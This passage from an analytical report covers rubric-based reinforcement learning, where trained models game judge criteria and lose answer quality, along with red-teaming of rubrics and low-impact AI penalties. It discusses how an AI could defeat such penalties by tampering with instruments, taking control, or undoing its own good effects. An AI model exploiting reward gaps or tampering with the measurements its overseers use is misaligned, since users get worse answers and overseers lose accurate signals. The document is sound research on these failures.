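The same judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored both measures, so they moved in different directions because of the criteria. Its agreement with physicians is almost as high as their agreement with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on a standard measure). But the size of the fall depends on the judge. The fall was only 8.2 points with a judge from the same family as the one used in training. After the model's training, that judge accepted answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected on almost half of the physicians' criteria, up from about a quarter. The model had probably learned to produce answers that this family of judges accepts, so gaps in the list can't explain the whole 28-point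 fall.

An experiment without any training gives more direct evidence about the gaps. The researchers edited the original model's answers to 300 medical questions and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Removing the key advice lowered it by 0.9, and recommending a needless, risky test raised it by 0.3. Both changes are smaller than the 1.1-point rise from merely rewording an answer, so these two edits are close to free directions. An agent that had to keep the total score constant could make either edit. Even an agent that had to keep the score on every criterion constant could recommend the needless test, because no criterion forbids it.

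Training against a list doesn't always have this effect. The researchers also trained models on science, dialogue and creative writing, and scored them on four general criteria, such as answering the main request first and leaving out unhelpful material. The scores fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The paper leaves open why writing improved. The kind of list also differed by subject, with about 7.5 criteria per question in science and about 30 in the others, so the results can't separate the effect of the subject from that of the list.

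How strongly the training optimizes for the list may matter too. The researchers trained another model to imitate existing answers, each chosen from six for scoring highest on the criteria. This raised appropriateness in medicine from 54.1 to 66.3. The gain may have come from the answers being better than anything the small model could write, but the result shows that selecting answers with a list need not do the damage that reinforcement learning did.

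### Dropping, adapting and repairing criteria

A remedy can make the list cover more, or it can weaken the optimisation so that the model exploits gaps in the list less. Weaker optimisation may limit the harm, but it does not close the gaps.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, removed a random part of each list at every training step. This can't widen the list's coverage, because a subset of the criteria never spans more than the full set. It makes the reward noisier for answers that depend on a single criterion. Suppose two answers each lead their group by 10 points, one because of a single 10-point criterion and the other because of ten 1-point criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being absent, both leads average 5 points, but the standard deviation is 5 for the first answer and about 1.6 for the second. Yang and colleagues suggest that this noise slows the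 learning of superficial tricks, though they offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

The tests used a stronger judge than the one in training, and questions whose criteria had played no part in training. Dropping half the criteria raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 on the hardest HealthBench questions, and from 50.4 to 57.4 on ResearchQA, a set of questions about academic research. Dropping 60% brought the HealthBench score down to 27.7, slightly below ordinary training. Most of these results come from single training runs.

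Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. On ResearchQA, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 points in ordinary training. On the medical questions, ordinary training peaked at 31.2 around step 240, so stopping it there would have given a higher score than dropout's late average. Neth suggests doing this by switching an agent off when things start to get worse. Stopping at that peak would not have prevented the drop in appropriateness, which fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps in a rerun for *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

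In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) adapted the criteria during training. Their main concern was errors by the judge. When they took answers that met a criterion and deleted the content it required, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82% of the time. Their method pauses training at intervals to give more weight to the kinds of criteria the model often fails and to rewrite vague ones. A review step rejects any revision that changes what a criterion requires, so the adaptation doesn't widen the list, but the reward also includes fixed checks for unsupported claims, irrelevance, incoherence and padding, which do.

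On the hardest HealthBench questions, which Fan and Yoon kept out of training, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 13.0 for accuracy with their method and 10.6 with ordinary training. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 10.3 and 7.2. The added checks on relevance, coherence and padding don't seem to explain the gain. When Fan and Yoon kept those checks but froze the criteria and their weights, the smaller model's score dropped by 3.2 points, to slightly below ordinary training. The adaptation didn't produce a better list to use from the start either, since retraining with the final criteria gave only 9.0. The smaller model scored 13.3 with a different training algorithm and no adaptation. Each figure comes from one run, and the accuracy score doesn't measure whether the answers also became more concise or relevant.

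Repairing the list before training is the most direct attempt to close its gaps. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, used one language model to attack a list and repair it over several rounds:

1. An attacker writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect.
2. A separate judge confirms the defect.
3. A repairer adds or sharpens a criterion so that the answer no longer gets full marks.
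4. A reviewer checks that the other valid criteria have survived.

For example, an answer might name Paris as the capital of France but place it in Asia. If the list checks only the capital's name, the answer gets full marks, so the repairer adds a check on the continent. In this report's terms, the attacker searches for harmful free directions. Most of the improvement depended on the attacker writing out a complete bad answer. Lists repaired this way picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects and 70.1% for unrepaired lists.

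The repairs widen the list's coverage, mostly by improving existing criteria. On one set of questions, the average list grew only from 4.36 criteria to 4.66. Yang and colleagues then trained three small models with the repaired lists and compared their answers with a reference model's on AlpacaEval, a set of general requests. Adjusted for answer length, their win rates were 0.7 to 6.2 percentage points higher than those of models trained with unrepaired lists. Win rates measure whole answers, so they don't isolate the effect on particular criteria kept out of training. Successful attacks became rarer after a few rounds, but that is reassuring only if the model in training is no better at finding gaps than the attacker.

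### Changing how the scores combine

A weighted sum lets a model make up for a missed emergency referral with several easy reminders. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that this is a major cause of the fall in appropriateness, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues blame what the lists leave out. The paper tested its argument by sorting the criteria into two to five groups and giving credit for a group only if the answer met everything in it. The 32 criteria for the car accident became four groups, one about recognising an emergency. In the full method, a language model also rewrote each group as a short description and added a condition that would fail the whole group, such as presenting the situation as non-urgent.

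The table gives results for Qwen3-4B on medical questions, averaged over three runs except for the original model.

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Groups, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall mark for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Groups, rewritten with failure conditions | 36.8 | 35.0 |
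| One rewritten group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| Weighted sum plus an appropriateness criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Rewritten groups plus an appropriateness criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |
| Weighted sum with a strong penalty for drifting from the original model | 49.3 | 28.4 |

Grouping the criteria in their original wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. It prevented the model from trading some criteria for others, as a protected list also would. It neither widened the list nor weakened the optimisation, since coverage also rose. The failure conditions do widen the list a little, but removing them lowered the score by only 2.3 points, which is within the variation between runs. Shortening the answers barely helped, so length alone does not explain the fall in appropriateness.

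The version with one group comes closest to setting a minimum for every entry, because an answer gets no reward unless it satisfies the whole description. Appropriateness still ended 17 points below its starting level. This is a rough test, because about two thirds of the time all eight answers to a question received the same mark, so the model learned nothing from them. But it suggests that much of the harm remains when the model can't trade one criterion for another, which supports Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation.

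Adding the missing quality to the list helped about as much as grouping did. The researchers added one criterion to every list, which was whether the answer addressed the question, stayed in scope and suited the person asking. With a weighted sum, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2. Combined with the rewritten groups, it raised appropriateness to 43.1, recovering about 60% of the loss. Because the new criterion covers almost the same thing as the physicians' criteria, this result is close to protecting an attribute by naming it. It doesn't show that other criteria on the list can protect that attribute.

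Even then, appropriateness stayed 11 points below the original model's. The new criterion carried only as much weight as an average group, so gains elsewhere could still offset losses on it. The training judge also applied it badly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the original model's answers that had failed the criterion and found that 52% should have passed.

The strong penalty for drifting from the original model restored more appropriateness than any change to the list did, but only because it weakened the optimisation. Coverage rose by 1.8 points, about a third of the gain from ordinary training.

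## Choosing a list without knowing the resource map

Every test so far starts from a resource map, and nobody has one for a country or a planet. Trials like the one with clinics and schools would fill in a few entries at a time. A designer who can't wait for them might try to do without the map by listing so many different things that anything left out is bound to depend on something listed.

### Twenty billion questions

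Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) worked out a proposal of this kind in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. They wanted an AI with a crude goal, such as making paperclips, to make a few more paperclips and otherwise leave the world alone. Under the heading "Twenty billion questions", they describe the world by a huge number of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the average night-time brightness at the South Pole, the speed at which Jupiter's moon Io rotates, and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They think constraining a superintelligent AI would take millions, if not billions, of these variables.

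The AI doesn't have to keep the variables at their present values. It has to keep them close to what they would have been if nobody had ever switched it on, so it can let a growing tree grow. To give that comparison a definite meaning, the signal that switches the AI on travels along a wire and through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let *X* be the event that the signal arrives and ¬*X* the event that it doesn't. The AI then maximises

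*U* = *u* − *μR*,

where *u* is its score on the goal, *μ* sets the strength of the penalty, and *R* is the penalty itself:

*R* = max over *w* of |P(*V*_w given *X*) − P(*V*_w given ¬*X*)|.

Here *V*_w is the list of values that the variables take in a possible world *w*, with continuous variables rounded into bins, and P is the AI's estimate of probability. The penalty is zero if every combination of values is as likely with the AI as without it. The score *u* has an upper limit so that a huge success can't outweigh a huge penalty. Nobody has to measure the variables, because the AI works from its own predictions. The designers have to leave out anything that directly reveals whether the AI is on, such as its own electricity use, but they could include the electricity use of a whole country.

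Armstrong and Levinstein argue that the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables. Since the AI must satisfy all the constraints at once, each new variable should make it much harder to find a plan that changes the world greatly without being noticed.

The formula works against this argument when the variables are hard to predict. Suppose the list has a hundred variables, and without the AI each would be high or low with equal probability, independently of the others. Each of the 2¹⁰⁰ combinations then has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. If the AI forces fifty of the variables high and leaves the others to chance, each combination that remains possible has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵. The penalty is the largest change in any combination's probability, so it is also about 10⁻¹⁵. If the list contained only one variable, the penalty for forcing it high would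 be 0.5. Comparing the variables one at a time avoids the problem, because the penalty is then 0.5 however many noisy variables the list contains. Armstrong and Levinstein allow for other versions of the penalty, and the rest of their argument doesn't depend on this one.

### What variety can do

Linear algebra supports part of the idea. Suppose the world has *n* resources and the designer picks rows in *general position*, meaning that no row lies in the span of fewer than *n* others. Rows with random entries are almost certain to have this property. For example, two rows span a plane, and a third row chosen at random from a space of three or more dimensions has probability zero of lying in that plane. Each new row therefore adds a dimension until there are *n* rows, which span the whole space. The designer can get this result without knowing any entry in the resource map.

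A list that spans everything also spans the goal, so the agent can do nothing. A shorter list in general position still lets the agent act, but it protects an omitted attribute exactly only if that attribute happens to lie in its span. In the larger district, three well-chosen entries fix all five attributes that residents care about, but three random mixtures of its four resources would almost certainly fix none of them.

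Such a list limits the damage. If the *k* listed rows point in uniformly random directions, the remainder of a typical omitted row is about √(1 − *k*/*n*) times as long as the whole row.

| Entries, as a share of the number of resources | Remainder, as a share of the row's length |
|---|---|
| 50% | 71% |
| 90% | 32% |
| 99% | 10% |
| 100% | 0% |

The goal's row shrinks at the same rate. A random list therefore slows useful work about as much as it slows the worst possible harm, so it acts more like a limit on the agent's power than a protection for particular attributes. That is close to what Armstrong and Levinstein wanted, which was low impact of every kind. To get useful work from such an AI, they suggest exempting chosen effects from the penalty. In one of their examples, people need two coordinates to aim a laser at an asteroid, and two AIs each calculate one of them, assuming the other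 AI is off. The laser would miss with only one correct coordinate, so each AI expects to have little impact, but together they hit the asteroid.

The proposal looks better if we count the agent's independent actions instead of the world's resources. Holding one attribute constant generally uses up one independent action, so twenty billion varied entries would be ample for an agent with fewer than twenty billion independent actions, however many resources the world has.

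But the exponential growth in combinations exaggerates the difficulty for a capable agent. With ten bins per variable, a random change to the world has something like a 1 in 10ᵏ chance of leaving *k* variables in their bins. An agent that knows a linear map can instead solve *k* equations, and each independent equation removes just one free direction. The real world's equations are far harder to solve, which is an obstacle for an agent of moderate ability but a smaller one for the superintelligent AI the list is supposed to constrain.

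A long list isn't necessarily varied. A designer may learn little more from closing prices on twenty stock exchanges than from closing prices on one. Like the two species of fish, near-copies can pass the rank test and still leave the agent plenty of room to change other attributes once each has a tolerance. Variables can also be useless even when they differ from one another. The coastal district's agent can't change the rotation of Io, so Io's row has a zero in every column that matters there. Including Io's rotation on the list wouldn't protect a hospital in the district, though it might reveal an AI that had begun to take the solar system apart.

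A designer who doesn't know the map can't easily tell which kind of variety a list has. Armstrong's earlier version of the proposal, *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012), suggests the GDP of every country, the sewage pumped through every city, ticket prices for travelling circuses and the pesticide used on strawberries. Most of these could depend on household income, although they sound unrelated and a few may well be.

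### An agent strong enough to hold the list in place

Armstrong and Levinstein concede that an extremely powerful AI could take control of the world and set the variables to whatever values it wants. They see the list as a way to catch the AI before it starts making sweeping changes. In his 2012 post, Armstrong similarly warned that an AI could in theory take over the cosmos while hardly changing GDP. He thought it more plausible that the AI would leave unchanged whatever instrument reports GDP to it.

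This second danger is the more serious one for a long list. Suppose the listed variables are readings, each equal to the true value plus whatever error the agent introduces by tampering. Each reading then depends on its own resource, the tampering, which the agent can adjust to cancel the effect of any real change. Protecting a billion readings would fix only those readings. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest defining the Shanghai figures as the output of one particular wire, and say the definition needn't be precise because the list contains so many other variables. Having many variables would help if tampering with each wire took separate effort, but not if all the wires ran through one network that the agent had broken into.

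A commenter on the 2012 post objected that the penalty could itself make an AI seek power. Small actions have large, unpredictable effects on things like the weather, so the AI might deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to return the world to the course it would otherwise have taken. Another commenter replied that the AI can always do nothing. If its score on the goal can't exceed 1, it will never accept a penalty above 1, so the designers only need to ensure that massive nanotechnology reliably incurs a penalty above 1. The reply is sound, but the penalty counts nanotechnology only if it changes something on the list that the AI doesn't put back, so the designers are again relying on the list to cover something that nobody named.

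The choice of comparison creates incentives too. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) tested several choices in small simulated grids in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. Most of their penalties measured how much an agent had reduced what it could still reach or achieve, but a list of variables would raise the same problem.

In one grid, a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person. Agents penalised for departures from the starting state took the dish off the belt under two of the three kinds of penalty, so the person couldn't eat it. In another grid, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that would carry it to destruction. When the penalty was instead based on a comparison with a world in which the agent had done nothing, many versions of the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Arbital's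 *Low impact* describes a larger-scale version of the same problem, in which an AI cures cancer and then keeps the annual number of deaths at what it would have been without the cure.

Comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step avoided both problems in the grids. But if the agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Krakovna and colleagues wanted to avoid defining side effects by a fixed set of features, because such features often take a lot of human input and are unlikely to scale to complex environments.

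Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, view the proposal more favourably in one respect. Some other penalties measure the agent's own power, which an agent can get round by building a second agent to act for it. A list of variables describes the world, so it doesn't matter which agent changes them. Naiff and Goel also think extra power would weaken this kind of penalty less than it would weaken penalties based on what the agent can still reach, though it would weaken both. A variable can be worth listing even if it doesn't matter for its own sake. Few people care about the Moon in itself, but its disappearance would change many things that people do care about.

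However, they don't think designers can avoid deciding what matters. They report Armstrong's 2021 argument about an AI whose variables describe large physical objects. The AI works out that its actions have pushed the Earth very slightly off balance, which will noticeably shift the orbits of the planets in a billion years. Killing every human would be trivial in comparison, measured by the mass displaced. A long and varied list of physical quantities could therefore still give human life almost no weight. *Low impact* also holds that people's values determine which variables are important. It adds that a list of dangerous variables may fail when an AI gains the ability to affect new things, so a list that once worked would then need checking again.

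### When the agent gains new means

If the larger district's agent gets a fleet of drones that can carry ore at night, the table needs a new column for noise. The drones are noisy, and noise harms children and hospital patients. Nobody had included noise before because it had always been constant. The new column has an entry of −1 for child health, −1 for hospital service and 0 for fish stocks, lighting and schooling. A list of those last three therefore no longer fixes the other two. The agent can now raise factory output by moving more ore with the drones, which lowers child health and hospital service while everything on the list stays level.

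Adding child health repairs the list. With fish stocks and lighting held fixed, child health can stay level only if noise does, which keeps hospital service level too. One extra entry would have been enough even if noise had harmed a thousand attributes, because the list has to grow only with the number of new resources that affect what people value. How fast it must grow therefore depends on how fast an agent's new means create such resources.

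Wang and Huang argue that the growth is fast. In their model, an agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several dimensions of quality. Each dimension has its own *production function*, which shows how much quality a given amount of effort produces, with diminishing returns. The evaluation covers only some dimensions. The agent gives every dimension part of the weight that people give it, and the reward adds weight to the evaluated ones.

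For example, take two dimensions that people value equally, where quality is the square root of effort and the budget is 100 units of effort. Ideally, each would get 50 units and reach a quality of about 7.1. If evaluating only the first makes the agent weigh it twice as heavily as the second, the agent spends 80 units on it and 20 on the second. Quality is then about 8.9 and 4.5, and the total falls from 14.1 to 13.4.

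Wang and Huang next give the agent *T* tools that it can combine. Their fifth axiom says that the number of dimensions is at least

*T* + *αT*(*T* − 1)/2,

where *α* is the share of pairs of tools that interact in a way that matters. Each tool brings one dimension, which is whether the agent uses it correctly. Each interacting pair brings at least one more, such as whether the agent passes the output of one tool properly to the other. Evaluating a dimension costs at least some fixed amount, so if the budget for evaluation grows more slowly than *T*², the share of dimensions it covers falls towards zero. With *α* at 0.2 and enough money to check two dimensions per tool, the minimum numbers are as follows.

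| Tools | Dimensions | Most that evaluators can check | Share checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 | 19 | 100% |
| 100 | 1,090 | 200 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 100,900 | 2,000 | 2% |

Wang and Huang argue that giving a single score for everything the agent does would not avoid the problem, because the score gives the agent only one direction to follow and leaves it free in all the others, just as protecting a budget's total does.

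### Whether the new dimensions are independent

The figures in the table are calculated from the formula and count all dimensions, whether or not they are independent. The length of a protected list has to match the rank of the resource map, which can be much smaller than the number of dimensions. Wang and Huang's model gives each dimension its own production function and its own share of effort, which makes every row of the map independent. The model therefore assumes the rival case, in which a short list cannot work, and isn't evidence that the real world is like that.

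The fifth axiom addresses independence for only one pair at a time. It requires that the two tools' own dimensions don't fully determine the pair's dimension. All the pairs could still share a cause. Suppose the quality of each pair equals the quality of the first tool's use, plus that of the second, plus the care the agent takes whenever it passes data between tools. No pair's quality follows from its two tools alone, so the axiom holds. But with 100 tools and 1,090 dimensions, the rank is only 101, so a list of the 100 tools and any one interacting pair would fix the other 989 pairs.

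There is a good case that many interactions have separate causes. Bleach and an acidic drain cleaner are each useful, but they give off chlorine gas when mixed, and no amount of experience with other pairs of household products would reveal that. Wang and Huang cite the software engineer Fred Brooks's observation that the number of communication channels between modules grows quadratically with the number of modules. They also point out that giving an agent several tools would have no advantage if tools never interacted.

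That last point is a reason to expect some interactions, but not a constant *α*. With *α* at 0.2, each tool interacts with about 20 others when there are 100 tools, and with about 200 when there are 1,000. If each tool interacted with only five others regardless of the total, the number of dimensions would grow in proportion to the number of tools, and the evaluation budget could grow at the same rate. Engineers often design systems this way by making tools exchange data in a few standard formats.

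Wang and Huang concede that the number of dimensions depends on how an analyst divides up quality. Dividing it more finely raises the count without giving the agent any new way to do harm. They also concede that effort on evaluated dimensions can improve unevaluated ones. They say this weakens the distortion but doesn't remove it as long as some unevaluated dimension is imperfectly correlated with each evaluated one. For a protected list, that condition is too easy to meet. If fish stocks and lighting vary separately, child health is imperfectly correlated with each of them, even though the two together determine it exactly.

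Counting what the agent can vary also gives a smaller number than counting pairs. Suppose each tool is a single dial. In a linear map, turning two dials together has the same effect as adding up what each does alone, so *T* dials can change the world in at most *T* independent directions, and pairs add none. Interactions such as the one that produces chlorine gas make the map curve, but the agent still has only *T* dials. If *T* protected attributes have independent gradients with respect to the dials, the agent can't gradually turn any dial without changing at least one of those attributes, however many pairs interact. It could still jump to a distant setting with the same readings, just as sea temperatures above and below the fish's ideal can give the same reading. A theorem by Hassler Whitney implies that 2*T* + 1 measurements in general position would rule that out too, provided the states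 the dials can reach form a smooth, bounded surface. For 100 dials, that is 201 measurements instead of 1,090, though protecting them all would leave the agent unable to pursue its goal.

A real tool usually gives an agent more than one new thing to vary. The ability to write and run its own programs, or to hire people, is one tool that adds perhaps thousands. Counting tools could therefore greatly underestimate how much a list has to grow, even if pairs of tools matter less than Wang and Huang suppose.

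Other work on AI risk makes a similar independence assumption. The main theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* is that specifying a safe goal takes an astronomical number of bits. It assumes that the agent can't infer anything about how good one outcome is from how good another is. A second theorem relaxes this by grouping outcomes that are equally good, but it still assumes that the groups are independent of one another. The paper argues that the number of bits could remain enormous, because circumstances that rule out one outcome may also rule out similar ones, and the agent then needs instructions about a different group. That argument would be much weaker if the value of most groups followed from the value of a few, as the attributes in the district follow from three.

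*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining the models that score an AI's answers, builds both of Wang and Huang's ideas into a measure of risk. It compares a list of qualities with a list of tests, and if no test targets honesty, it gives honesty the highest possible risk whatever the other tests cover. For an agent with tools, it multiplies each risk by a factor that reaches about 6.6 at ten tools and 11 at fifteen, and caps the result at 1, so a risk of 0.1 becomes about 0.66 with ten tools and 1 with fifteen. The library describes this factor as a heuristic, so a high score reflects the assumption that risk grows rapidly with the number of tools and isn't evidence for that assumption.

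Wang and Huang suggest giving the same model more and more tools and measuring the qualities that the evaluation leaves out. If those qualities got worse, the result would support their prediction but wouldn't show whether the failures were independent. A single shared weakness, such as a tendency to make mistakes when passing data between tools, could cause failures on every pair. To test for independence, researchers could adapt the trial with clinics and schools by trying to train a model to handle one pair of tools badly while keeping its scores on each tool alone and on a few other pairs. If this worked for most pairs, each of them would need its own entry on the list.
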